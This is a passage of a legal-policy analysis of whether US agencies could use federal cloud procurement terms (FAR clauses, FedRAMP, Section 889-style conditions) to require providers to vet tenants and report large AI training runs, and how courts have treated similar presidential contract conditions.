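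The government used this method to apply the FAR rewrite before any formal rulemaking. According to National Law Review, the Council posted model text online without publishing it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and agencies had 30 days to adopt it. Nearly all did. OMB (2026) called these deviations temporary when it announced the first proposed rules in June, more than a year after the process began.

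An agency could impose a compute clause through a deviation, and its contractors might not see the text until it appeared in their next contract. A provider could challenge this by arguing that such a costly change needs public comment, whatever the agency calls it. Agencies can also use deviations to weaken a rule. In applying a ban on Chinese telecoms equipment, GSA sorted some of its orders by risk and stopped asking bidders for a formal statement on the low-risk and medium-risk ones.

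### Schedules and single purchases

GSA also runs the Federal Supply Schedule, a set of standing contracts from which agencies can order commercial products and services at bulk prices. GSA's senior procurement executive has shaped cloud buying through letters to the agency's purchasing staff, including one in December 2021 on paying for cloud services by use and another in March 2024 on software that runs in the cloud. GSA can use these letters to instruct its staff on how to buy, but it has to change the schedule contract to bind a provider. A seller that rejects the change risks losing its place on the schedule.

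This entry point has become more important since March 2025, when Trump ordered GSA to centralise federal purchasing and take over government-wide IT contracts. GSA is also willing to write terms about AI, as its AI clause of March 2026 shows.

A contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, could instead write a compute condition into one solicitation, the document that invites bids, without seeking public comment. The Council's proposed FAR text encourages agencies to share draft solicitations with industry, so providers would probably hear of the condition early. A bidder could then protest that the term restricts competition without serving any agency need. This argument would be strong against a company-wide condition in a contract for email storage.

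The terms in a solicitation bind only the companies that win the contract. They could still reach most of the large providers if the agency planned to hire several of them under one contract, and other agencies could copy the wording.

### FedRAMP approval

OMB created FedRAMP, the security check for cloud services, in 2011, and Congress put it into law in December 2022. GSA runs it, a board of officials oversees it, and OMB defines its scope. Cloud services need approval if they handle unclassified federal information on an agency's behalf. Crowell & Moring's *FedRAMP Revamp* (2024) lists exceptions, including search engines, social media used under agency policy, and some systems that serve a single agency. National security systems also fall outside FedRAMP.

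A provider seeking FedRAMP authorization has traditionally started by finding an agency to sponsor its application. An outside assessor tests the service, the agency decides whether to accept the risk, and FedRAMP reviews the file so that other agencies can rely on it. Those agencies must presume that the file is adequate for uses of the same or lower sensitivity. A condition on computing power imposed during this process would therefore affect sales to many agencies.

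Adding checks on private tenants would also change what FedRAMP is for. Brian Conrad, a former acting director of the program, said in FedScoop's *Could a FedRAMP rehaul usher in the US government's AI age?* that the process checks only whether a service protects federal data, not whether the software works as intended. An official who added such checks would have to explain how they protect that data.

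Federal approval for a cloud service is already hard to get. Finding a sponsor can take months or years, and the process can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions. Fifteen of the 24 agencies GAO reviewed had trouble getting authorised cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic have reached agencies through clouds that already had approval, so a condition on those clouds would also affect how AI developers sell to the government.

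Since March 2025, FedRAMP has tried to speed up authorization through a programme called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the manually written paperwork with automated evidence. In January 2026 it published six further proposals for comment. According to Wiley's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes To Cloud Authorization Process* (2026), a service that passed a one-time assessment would be "FedRAMP Certified", while one that could keep demonstrating its security would be "FedRAMP Validated". Some providers could apply without a sponsor if they submitted a complete file by December 16, 2026. Others could temporarily get a basic approval based on an outside security audit.

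FedRAMP also proposed that providers using its older process submit their data in machine-readable form from September 30, 2026. A provider that still had not done so a year later might lose its certification. These submissions could in principle include reports on compute, although they currently describe the provider's security and contain no information about tenants. Another proposal would require providers to report what they pay their assessors. FedRAMP acknowledged that this information is sensitive, but Congress had told it to collect data on costs. FedRAMP has no similar instruction about AI training.

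### Whether a bidder is responsible

Before awarding a contract, the contracting officer must decide that the bidder is "responsible", meaning that it has the money, capacity, record and integrity to do the work. Because this decision is about the company rather than the product, it might seem a natural place for a company-wide condition. The Council proposed new text for this part of the FAR in September 2026.

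A contracting officer would struggle to use it for this purpose. Without a published standard for checking tenants, a rejected bidder could protest that the officer had invented one. A provider could also persuade the officer that it checked its tenants, then stop after winning the contract, unless the contract required the checks.

### Three widths

The way a condition is introduced determines which contracts contain it. How much of the provider's business it covers depends on its wording, with roughly three possibilities.

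A contract-only condition covers only the service that the provider sells to the government. Most federal cloud purchases have little to do with training AI. According to GAO, the government spends more than $10 billion a year on cloud contracts, for things like storage, databases, word processing and business software such as payroll. If the clause requires a report on any large training run within the contract, the provider will almost never have anything to report, unless an agency trains a huge model of its own.

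A wider condition applies to every customer of a product or data-centre region (a group of data centres that a provider runs as one location). Congress has ordered a product-level condition on computer chips, under which agencies may not buy products or services that contain certain semiconductors from Chinese manufacturers such as SMIC. JD Supra's *FAR Council Proposes Rule Restricting Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* describes the rule meant to carry out this ban. A supplier could comply by using other chips in what it sells to agencies.

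The broadest contract conditions are company-wide and govern the provider's dealings with all its private tenants, including those in data centres that no federal agency uses.

For compute governance, a condition that covers a whole cloud region is often no better than one that covers only the contracted service, because many providers serve agencies from separate regions. An opinion article in The Hill describes these "GovClouds" as physically separate from commercial infrastructure. Most providers chose to build a separate, isolated version of their service for customers that need FedRAMP approval, according to Coalfire's *Highlights from OMB M-24-15*. A rule for everyone in the government region therefore does not reach private AI developers who rent their chips elsewhere.

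### What the 2024 memo changed

OMB (2024) replaced FedRAMP's original rules in July 2024 with memorandum M-24-15, which aimed to move agencies from separate government clouds to the services that businesses use. According to the text on FedRAMP's website, the programme should not "incentivize or require" providers to build dedicated federal offerings. OMB gave GSA a year to produce a plan for moving agencies off government-specific infrastructure.

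The reasoning was mostly practical. Coalfire explains that commercial services get more investment, better security maintenance and new features sooner. An Oracle executive told FedScoop in 2025 that while the company's existing services waited for approval, it kept adding new AI services for its commercial customers.

A condition on a cloud region would reach more private tenants under OMB's policy, though OMB was not trying to regulate them. If the Labor Department stored its files in an ordinary commercial region, a condition on that region would also cover a start-up training a model there. The policy also strengthens the security case for vetting tenants, because agencies would share infrastructure with other customers.

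A provider could answer that cloud services are supposed to keep customers separate, and that FedRAMP already tests whether they do. If the separation works, another customer's training run doesn't endanger the agency's files. If it fails, a small customer could be as dangerous as a large one, so checking only very large AI customers would be an odd remedy.

The memo also does not require FedRAMP approval for data centres that handle no federal information, so a provider can easily avoid the requirement by putting its largest training clusters on a site with no government work. Agencies may not want to leave government-only clouds either. LexBlog points out that some probably consider them more secure.

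### Section 889

The main precedent for a company-wide condition is Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which became law in August 2018. It covers certain telecoms equipment and services from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and certain video surveillance and telecoms products from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua.

Part A, which took effect in August 2019, bars agencies from buying anything that relies on the covered equipment as a substantial or essential component, or as critical technology. Part B, which took effect a year later, bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses such equipment, even if the use is unrelated to its federal work. A firm that sells desks to the Navy could lose the contract because its warehouse network runs on Huawei equipment.

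The FAR Council published its Part B rule, *Prohibition on Contracting With Entities Using Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services* (2020), in the Federal Register on July 14, and it took effect on August 13. The Council cited urgency and accepted comments until September 14, a month after companies had to comply. The ban applied to new contracts, and agencies had to add it when they extended old ones or placed new orders under standing contracts. The rule was still interim in June 2026, when the Council incorporated it into the FAR rewrite.

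The rule uses two pieces of standard text. FAR 52.204-24 requires bidders to state whether they use the equipment, and FAR 52.204-25 contains the ban and a duty to report any equipment that a contractor discovers later. Before making the statement, a company must conduct a "reasonable inquiry", which means reviewing the information it already has and does not have to include an audit. An inaccurate statement is a breach of contract and can lead to termination.

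A similar standard would be more demanding for a cloud provider than it sounds, because the provider already keeps records on its tenants. The standard would not catch a tenant that had lied about its owner unless the lie was evident from those records.

#### Costs and waivers

The Council estimated that Part B would cost contractors at least $12 billion in the first year and $2.4 billion in each later year. About $11 billion of the first-year cost came from one form. The Council assumed that 102,792 companies would each complete it 378 times a year, taking three hours each time at $94.76 an hour. It expected the government to spend another $11 billion reading the forms. It did not estimate the cost of finding and replacing the equipment because it had no reliable data on either.

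A newer estimate suggests that most of this paperwork was avoidable. In the Federal Register's *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026), the Council estimated 73,519 responses and 213,987 hours a year for Section 889 and several other security rules together. The 2020 assumptions imply about 117 million hours for the one form, over 500 times as many. At the 2020 wage, the new total would cost about $20 million. The two estimates use different methods, but the process would also be simpler under the Council's 2026 proposal. A company would confirm that it complies by submitting a bid, and would file details only if it had a problem to disclose.

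Paperwork would matter even less for a compute condition that covered only a few large providers. The main expense would be checking tenants and losing some of them, much as the unmeasured cost of Section 889 is that of replacing equipment.

Congress allowed two kinds of waiver. The head of an agency could grant a company a one-time extension, case by case, to no later than August 13, 2022. The company had to justify the extra time, list its covered equipment and submit a plan to remove it. The agency had to consult the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and notify Congress. The Council expected this process to take at least a few weeks, long enough that a busy agency might choose another bidder. The Director of National Intelligence could also grant waivers in the interests of national security, and these had no expiry date.

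A compute clause would need some equivalent. An agency might be unable to move its systems to another cloud quickly if a provider failed to comply, so a waiver with a deadline and a repair plan would be more credible than a threat to end the contract immediately.

#### Evidence of effect

There is little evidence of how well Part B has worked. The Council forecast that some companies would leave the federal market and prices would rise, and it was particularly worried about technology firms. The Rural Wireless Association estimated that at least a quarter of its carriers would be affected. The 2026 figures measure paperwork, not how much Huawei equipment contractors have removed.

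The rule has lasted, and the Council's rewrite keeps it. Agencies can evidently keep a ban on some of contractors' own business practices in place for at least six years. A similar ban might not change the behaviour of a company like Microsoft, because replacing a router costs far less than turning away a tenant worth billions.

#### How far the precedent goes

Congress wrote both parts of Section 889 and left the Council little choice about Part B. The Council considered doing nothing but rejected that option because the law would go unenforced. The ownership disclosures, the semiconductor ban and the rules on Chinese drones also began as statutes. Section 889 therefore shows that a company-wide condition can work as a contract term, but not that an agency may create one on its own.

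Even Part B doesn't reach a contractor's customers. In its 2026 proposal, the Council clarified that commercial sales, maintenance, testing and warranty services don't count as "using" the banned equipment, as Wiley explains in *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain* (2026). On this reading, a contractor could sell Huawei equipment to a private customer without breaking the ban on use. A compute condition would regulate such private sales, which makes it more intrusive than the broadest purchasing ban in the FAR.

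Part B also applies only to the legal entity that signs the contract. In 2020 the Council asked for comments on whether to extend it to that company's US parents, subsidiaries and affiliates. If a compute condition covered only the signing entity, a provider could keep its private business outside the condition by selling to agencies through one subsidiary and renting AI chips to private developers through another.

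A contractor must pass Part A on to all its subcontractors, a duty called flow-down, but it does not have to pass on Part B. Congress wrote Part B for companies with which an agency "enters into a contract", and an agency has no contract with a subcontractor. The 2026 proposal keeps this difference.

Agencies often buy technology through resellers such as Carahsoft. If a reseller holds the contract and a large provider supplies the service, a compute condition modelled on Part B would bind only the reseller unless it flowed down to the provider. Flow-down would not reach the provider's private tenants, because they aren't subcontractors. The provider would have to write any duties for them into its own customer agreements.

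### A sample clause

The following illustrative clause uses the 10^26 threshold from Biden's 2023 order and the 72-hour reporting period from the Council's 2026 proposal.

A clause in a federal cloud contract could set rules for the AI chips that the contractor uses to perform that contract. Before giving a tenant enough of this capacity to reach a reporting threshold within 90 days at 34% utilisation, the contractor would have to establish who owns the tenant and obtain a signed statement of whether the tenant will train an AI model. The threshold would be 10^26 operations until the Department of Commerce publishes a different figure. Within 72 hours of learning that a tenant has started a training run likely to reach the threshold, the contractor would have to report the tenant's name, the start date, the location of the chips and the estimated number of operations to the Department. The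 report could not contain the tenant's code, data or model. The contractor would have to keep its records of each run for three years and use them only to comply with the clause. Any part of the contractor's own corporate group that uses these chips would count as a tenant, and the contractor would have to include the clause in any subcontract for cloud services under the contract.

Paragraph (f) makes this a contract-only condition. A region-wide version would read "all AI chips in any data-centre region from which the Contractor performs this contract", and a company-wide version would read "all AI chips that the Contractor and its affiliates own, lease or operate".

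Suppose a provider has 215,000 H100 chips in three places. Agencies rent all 5,000 chips in its government region. Its commercial region has 60,000, and Developer A rents 40,000 of them to train a model. The other 150,000 are on a new campus with no government customers, where Developer B rents 120,000 for a larger run. A tenant needs about 38,000 chips to reach the threshold in 90 days, so both developers qualify.

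| Version of paragraph (f) | Chips covered | Developers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Contract-only | 5,000 | None |
| Region, if agencies use only the government region | 5,000 | None |
| Region, if some agencies also store files in the commercial region | 65,000 | A |
| Company-wide | 215,000 | A and B |

Under the contract-only version, even an agency using all 5,000 government chips for a single model would trigger a report only if the run lasted almost two years.

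The region version covers Developer A only because some agencies followed OMB's advice and moved into the commercial region. The provider could avoid the report by moving Developer A to the campus before training starts, or by persuading the agencies to return to the government region, against OMB's advice. The region version never covers Developer B, which has three times as many chips.

The company-wide version covers both developers and any laboratory the provider owns. It also applies to data centres abroad, where local privacy law might forbid the provider from reporting a customer to the US government. An agency could limit the clause to chips in the United States, but large developers would then have a reason to train their models abroad.

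A company-wide condition needs only one contract with each provider, while narrower conditions cover more as more agencies adopt them. If the Defense Department alone added a company-wide condition to its contracts with the four large providers by class deviation, it would cover their private customers as fully as a government-wide FAR clause would. The department could do this in weeks, without public comment. It would need legal authority other than Section 889, which covers only Chinese telecom and surveillance equipment.

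## Why the executive might act without a new statute, and where courts have stopped it

A clause covering every private tenant of the four large providers would need a legal basis, and Congress has not supplied an obvious one. No federal statute requires cloud providers to find out which American companies are training large AI models on their chips. Presidents have tried to achieve part of this with older powers over foreign emergencies, defence production and exports, but none of these currently requires a provider to check its American tenants.

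### Emergency powers and foreign customers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a President who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. On January 19, 2021, President Trump used it to order identity checks on the foreign customers of American cloud providers. He was worried about hackers who rented American servers for an attack and then moved to new ones before investigators caught up. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a requirement to report on AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the requirements of both orders in one proposed rule.

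Under that proposal, American providers would verify the identity of any foreigner who opened or kept an account, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also report to the Commerce Department when they knew a transaction could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The department would define such models and update the definition as the technology changed. After an investigation, it could order providers to restrict accounts from a particular country or person. A provider could be exempted from the identity checks by showing that its security programme already followed best practice.

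In 2021 the bureau had asked for views on the identity checks and received 21 comments. Commenters said providers collected no uniform set of data at sign-up, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. This is much less than the bank accounts and identity documents that Heim and colleagues describe, perhaps because the comments concerned ordinary small accounts. Some commenters doubted that the checks would stop skilled hackers. Others expected foreign customers to move to foreign clouds if the US government could cut them off.

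A provider can't identify its foreign customers without asking all customers where they are from, and respondents generally supported verifying all new customers. But the rule would have required reports only on foreigners, so a provider would have done nothing further once it learned that a tenant was American.

The Commerce Department never finished the rule, as far as the public record shows. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as a proposal that is not in force. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the required reports on AI training lost their legal basis, but Trump's own 2021 order on identity checks remained in force. A draft House bill, *Know Your Customer Rules for U.S. Cloud Computing Companies* (2026), would direct the department to impose checks on foreign customers, which suggests that its sponsors had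 stopped waiting for the department to finish the rule.

A President would struggle to apply the emergency statute to American tenants, because the statute requires a foreign interest in the transaction. The Supreme Court has also become stricter about how Presidents use it. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), six justices held that the statute does not authorize tariffs, even though it lets a President "regulate" imports.

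### Reports under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put defence orders ahead of other orders and collect information about American industry. Biden used the power to collect information for the reporting requirements in his 2023 order. These requirements applied to American companies, including any cloud provider that owned a large enough cluster. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but Trump revoked the order before the department had finalised the rule.

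A later President could require the reports again, because the revocation didn't change the Act. However, Congress renews most of the Act's powers for only a few years at a time. Critics of Biden's order also argued that a power to survey the country's industrial capacity does not extend to permanent supervision of AI safety, and the courts never settled the point. Officials can use the survey power to demand information, but not to make a provider refuse a tenant.

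### Export controls and the Remote Access Security Act

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports, re-exports and transfers of sensitive goods, software and technology. Renting out a chip does not obviously count as any of these, because the chip stays where it is. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise companies that its rules did not apply to the service of providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user. That was still its position in January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

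The Remote Access Security Act would extend the bureau's licensing and enforcement powers to remote access. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Senator Dave McCormick's office had announced a bipartisan Senate version the previous month in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), arguing that the 2018 law does not explicitly address remote access. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but objects that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

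The Commerce Department then acted without it. Its November rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), attaches the restriction to the hardware through the export licences described earlier. If an overseas data centre exceeds the rule's limit on Chinese customers after the chips arrive, the department treats the change of use as a new "transfer" that needs its own licence. The rule also covers overseas data centres run by American companies.

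WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the department has the authority to do all of this. The law firm points out that the department lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. The rule also requires data centres that already serve such customers to obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, but does not specify which prohibition they would otherwise break.

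The department's position on past rentals is even more contentious. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it now maintains that renting out these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since October 2023, when it barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The 2023 rule did not say that it covered renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about earlier deals contestable. The interim final rule has been in force since November 19, and the department is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

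Eastland reported that congressional leaders agreed in early December to put the AI Overwatch Act, which also covers remote access from China, into the annual defence bill. If it passes, the overseas rule will have a stronger legal basis. The Remote Access Security Act will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Even a secure export rule would not solve the domestic problem. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports the views of a working group on export controls convened by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The group thought it "quite doable" to limit access to data centres overseas, because the government can attach the limits to the export of the chips. It saw harder legal questions about foreigners who remotely use data centres inside the United States. The case for applying export laws to an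 American tenant that uses chips in Virginia is weaker still.

Tang and Tran also describe something close to a procurement condition. When the department began approving sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026, its licences required sellers to disclose prospective remote users and forbade unauthorised access by third parties. The seller accepts duties concerning other people's use of the chips to get the licence. A compute condition would offer a government contract in exchange for similar duties.

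### The government as a buyer

The Institute for Law & AI expected robust oversight to need new legislation. An agency would need authority under an existing statute to order cloud providers directly to check their American customers.

Procurement offers the executive a way to act without a new statute, because a buyer doesn't need regulatory power to set its terms and a provider that dislikes them can decline the contract. The Supreme Court endorsed this principle in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), reasoning that the government, like a private business, may decide whom to deal with and on what conditions.

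The President spends money that Congress has appropriated, under purchasing laws that Congress has written. The President's general power to set purchasing policy comes from the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act. It lets the President set policies he considers necessary to carry out the Act, provided they are consistent with it. The Act's stated purpose is to give the government an "economical and efficient" system for buying and supplying goods and services. Since the 1960s, Presidents have cited it for policies on matters it never mentions, such as wages and vaccines, and courts have had to decide how closely such policies must be linked to economy and efficiency.

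The table lists five orders that reached the federal appeals courts. Most of these courts cover a region, and a few handle special subjects. One court's rulings do not bind the others. The D.C. Circuit, in Washington, hears many challenges to presidential action.

| Order | What it governed | Rulings on appeal | What became of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter's wage and price standards, 1978 | The contractor's pay and prices generally | Upheld, 1979 | Reagan ended it in 1981 |
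| Clinton's ban on permanently replacing strikers, 1995 | The contractor's labour relations | Struck down, 1996 | It ended with the ruling |
| Bush's notices about union rights, 2001 | Notices in the contractor's workplaces | Upheld, 2003 | Obama revoked it in 2009 |
| Biden's vaccine mandate, 2021 | Staff on federal contracts, and others at the same sites | Blocked in three circuits, upheld in one | Biden revoked it in 2023 |
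| Biden's $15 minimum wage, 2021 | Work on or connected with federal contracts | Upheld in two circuits, rejected in one | Trump revoked it in 2025 |

#### Kahn and Reich

In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), unions challenged an anti-inflation order by President Carter. It required companies with government contracts worth more than $5 million to certify that they followed his standards on pay and prices, which limited pay rises to about 7% a year. The full D.C. Circuit upheld the order because it had a close enough link to economy and efficiency, since the government would pay less if contractors held down their prices. The judges accepted that an agency might sometimes have to reject the cheapest bidder for breaking the standards, but thought the policy would probably save money over time. They added that they were not giving the President a blank cheque.

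The unions also argued that Congress had forbidden mandatory wage and price controls. The court replied that Carter's programme was not mandatory, since nobody has a right to a government contract. This reasoning would help the government defend a compute condition, because it could describe the checks on tenants as terms the provider freely accepted.

*Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996) makes that argument much weaker. President Clinton had barred agencies from signing large contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, reasoning that such companies have worse labour relations and do worse work. The D.C. Circuit struck down the order because federal labour law allows employers to hire permanent replacements, and the President could not use contracts to take that right away. In 1986, the Supreme Court had rejected a similar policy in Wisconsin, which refused to buy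 from companies that repeatedly broke labour law. The justices treated the refusal as regulation because it punished conduct unrelated to the quality or price of what the state bought.

The judges in *Reich* did not decide whether the order met the economy and efficiency test, though they doubted the government's claim that almost nothing limits the President's power under the Act. So *Kahn* remains good law in the D.C. Circuit, but it does not let a President override another statute.

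The same court was lenient again in 2003, in *UAW-Labor Employment and Training Corp. v. Chao*. President Bush had required contractors to post notices telling workers that they did not have to join a union. The judges upheld the order, though they conceded that its link to efficient purchasing might look thin and that one could plausibly argue the notices would make purchasing less efficient. A lawyer defending a compute condition would want the case heard in this circuit.

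#### The vaccine mandate

In September 2021 President Biden required federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against Covid-19. Contractors employ about a fifth of the American workforce, and the mandate covered people who did no government work if they shared a site with those who did. The administration justified it by arguing that vaccinated workers would take less sick leave, so contractors would finish on time and at lower cost.

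The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected the argument in *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022), writing that if reducing absence was enough, a President could order contractors' employees to lose weight. The Sixth Circuit objected in *Kentucky v. Biden* (2023) that the Act concerns how the government buys and does not let the President make contractors' own workforces more efficient. The Eleventh Circuit, in *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), relied partly on the law that requires open competition for federal contracts. That law lets an agency restrict who can bid only as far as its own needs require or another law allows.

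The Ninth Circuit, which covers the west coast, upheld the mandate in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023). Biden withdrew the mandate weeks later, and the court then erased its ruling because there was nothing left to decide. The three rulings against the mandate still stand.

A compute condition shares the main weakness that these courts identified. The administration argued that workers' health affects a contractor's costs, which in turn affect the government's bill, and the judges saw no limit to this reasoning. The argument for a compute condition has at least as many steps. An unvetted tenant might train a dangerous model, someone might use the model to attack a federal agency, and the government might have to pay for the damage. The same reasoning could justify rules for almost any technology company's customers.

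#### The minimum wage

Biden also raised the minimum wage on federal contracts to $15 an hour from January 2022. The Tenth Circuit upheld this in *Bradford v. Department of Labor* (2024), a case brought by river-rafting companies that held permits to operate on federal land. The judges accepted the administration's view that better pay would improve productivity and reduce staff turnover. The Fifth Circuit, which had blocked the vaccine mandate, upheld the wage in *Texas v. Trump* (2025).

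The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Nebraska v. Su* (2024). It held that the words "economical and efficient" state the Act's purpose and do not themselves grant power, so a President must be carrying out one of the Act's more specific provisions. On this reading, the Act would authorize almost no compute conditions, not even one much narrower than a company-wide clause. The Supreme Court declined to hear the rafting companies' appeal in January 2025, and Trump revoked the $15 wage two months later. The Court has still not ruled on how much power the Act gives the President.

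How much of a contractor's business an order covers clearly matters in court, but it doesn't explain every ruling. The minimum wage, which applied only to work on or connected with federal contracts, fared better than the vaccine mandate, which also covered other staff. Carter's standards applied to the whole company and survived, probably because they promised the government lower prices. A company-wide compute condition would have neither the narrow scope nor the promise of lower prices. If a provider spent $30 million a year checking its private tenants and recovered a tenth of that from agencies, the government would pay $3 million more a year for the same storage.

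### Major questions

In recent years the Supreme Court has required agencies to point to clear permission from Congress when they claim a power of vast economic and political significance. The Court set out this rule, the major questions doctrine, most fully in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). A vague or old statute is not enough, and the Procurement Act is both vague and old.

The appeals courts disagree about whether the major questions doctrine applies to purchasing. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits applied it to the vaccine mandate for federal contractors. In *Bradford*, the Tenth Circuit did not think it applied to the contractor minimum wage, because the government was managing its own contracts, not regulating the public. The Ninth Circuit suggested in *Mayes* that the doctrine restrains agencies but not the President, but that ruling is no longer precedent. Chief Justice Roberts and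 two other justices relied on the doctrine in voting to strike down Trump's tariffs in 2026, which makes it harder to argue that presidential orders are exempt. Three other justices reached the same result without it.

The government could argue that a company-wide compute condition is a small matter because it would bind about four companies, all of which chose to sell to the government, while the vaccine mandate affected millions of workers. But a court would probably look at the effect on the industry rather than the number of companies bound. These companies own most of the world's rented AI compute, and any AI developer that needs tens of thousands of chips would have trouble avoiding them.

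Recent bills would also count against the government. In *West Virginia*, the justices noted that Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected a programme like the one the agency wanted. Members of Congress have now introduced several bills on cloud customers, including the Remote Access Security Act and the draft on identity checks. A challenger could argue that Congress is still deciding what providers should have to do, and that these bills would be unnecessary if the President already had the power. The government's best reply is that all the bills concern foreign adversaries. Congress has not debated and rejected checks on American tenants, though it has not approved them either.

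### Other laws that the condition must respect

Since *Reich*, a challenger's simplest argument has been that a contract condition conflicts with another statute. A condition that requires cloud providers to report on their tenants appears to conflict with the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act forbids companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from knowingly giving a government body records about a customer, even records that don't include the contents of any files. Those records include a tenant's name and number of chips. The main exceptions are for legal orders, emergencies that threaten life, and the customer's consent.

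When Congress required cloud companies to report child sexual abuse material, an existing duty that Heim and colleagues cite as an example, it did so by statute and added a matching exception to the 1986 law. In June 2026 two members of the House introduced a Cloud Security Act that would amend existing law so that providers could voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One of them, Josh Gottheimer, argued that companies needed "legal clarity" to do this. If providers need a change in the law to report voluntarily, a contract clause that compels them to report looks vulnerable to legal challenge.

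A drafter could get around the problem by using the exception for consent. The clause would require the provider to have large AI tenants agree to the reports in their customer agreements. Courts have often accepted consent in standard terms, but a tenant could object that it had no real choice if the government made every large provider impose the same term. Requiring providers to keep records, and to hand them over only in response to a subpoena or warrant, would avoid the problem altogether.

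The Court of Federal Claims, which hears disputes about government contracts, has since ruled against another presidential policy under the competition statute that troubled the Eleventh Circuit. Biden had ordered agencies to require project labour agreements, which are deals made with unions before hiring begins, on federal construction projects worth at least $35 million. In *MVL USA v. United States* (2025), the court sided with builders who had protested. Agencies had imposed the agreements on particular projects even though their own research indicated that the agreements would reduce competition or raise prices. The President's order did not excuse the agencies from showing that the agreements were needed. A bidder could cite the case in a protest against a company-wide compute condition.

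### Notice and comment

The Administrative Procedure Act, which makes agencies consult the public before they issue most rules, exempts matters relating to government contracts. A separate purchasing statute, the source of the 60-day rule described earlier, fills much of the gap by requiring public comment on any purchasing policy that has a significant effect outside the agency or a significant cost for contractors. A policy issued without comment because it is urgent can only be temporary.

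The President is not an agency and can sign an order without seeking public comment. The duty to seek comment applies when officials turn the order into a contract clause. Agencies put the vaccine mandate into contracts through class deviations, the fast route described earlier, while the FAR Council opened a formal rulemaking that it never completed. A reporting clause limited to work under the contract might cost so little that no comment would be necessary. A company-wide clause would change how providers deal with their private customers, an effect that is hard to call insignificant.

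If a court blocked a clause only because officials had skipped public comment, the Council could propose the clause again and wait for comments. That process would also produce a record of the clause's costs and the reasons for it, which would help the clause meet the economy and efficiency test. But public comment could not make up for a lack of authority under the Procurement Act.

### Constitutional limits

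Even Congress can't attach every condition it likes to federal money. *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) concerned a law that funded groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups objected that this would alienate the people they were trying to help. The Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to two, holding that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use it to control what recipients say outside the programme.

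This ruling probably would not stop the government from requiring a company to check owners, count operations and keep records across its whole business, even though such a condition is designed to reach beyond the service the government buys. The ruling protects freedom of speech, and a company has no comparable constitutional right to rent out chips without asking who the customer is. Section 889 also reaches beyond the funded work, and nobody would expect this ruling to protect a contractor that wanted to keep using Huawei routers.

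The risk is greater if the condition concerns what tenants create. Some courts have treated computer code as speech, and an AI model trained on text produces more text. If the government required providers to refuse any developer whose models expressed certain political views, a provider could argue that the government was using a data storage contract to control speech elsewhere, as in the 2013 case. A clause that depends only on the amount of compute is much easier to defend.

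Requiring cloud providers to report on their customers also raises the question of whether the reports are unlawful searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest records to police on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest the demand before a judge first. In 2019, a federal court used similar reasoning to block a New York City law that would have made Airbnb hand over data about its hosts every month. But in 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that banks report large cash transactions. Cloud providers would also have a weaker objection than hotels because they would have agreed to the compute condition in a contract. Reports on a few very large training runs would be more like the bank reports than New York's demand for data on every host, especially if the provider could contest a request.

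### Which version would survive

An agency has a straightforward case for a condition that covers only the servers it pays for. It can specify how a provider handles those servers, just as it can specify locks on a warehouse. The customers on those servers are mostly government bodies, so reports about them raise few privacy problems. The strongest objection is that the clause adds paperwork and achieves nothing, since agencies rarely train large models. But courts don't usually strike down a contract term for being pointless, and a small burden with some security benefit should satisfy every circuit except possibly the Ninth. There, the agency could rely on its ordinary power to describe what it needs.

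To defend a company-wide condition, the government would cite *Kahn* for the President's broad discretion and *Chao* to show that the link to efficiency can be weak. It would also argue that the same engineers and much of the same software serve agencies and private tenants, even where the servers are separate. This is a serious argument for requiring providers to check who their customers are, but a much weaker one for requiring them to report customers' training runs.

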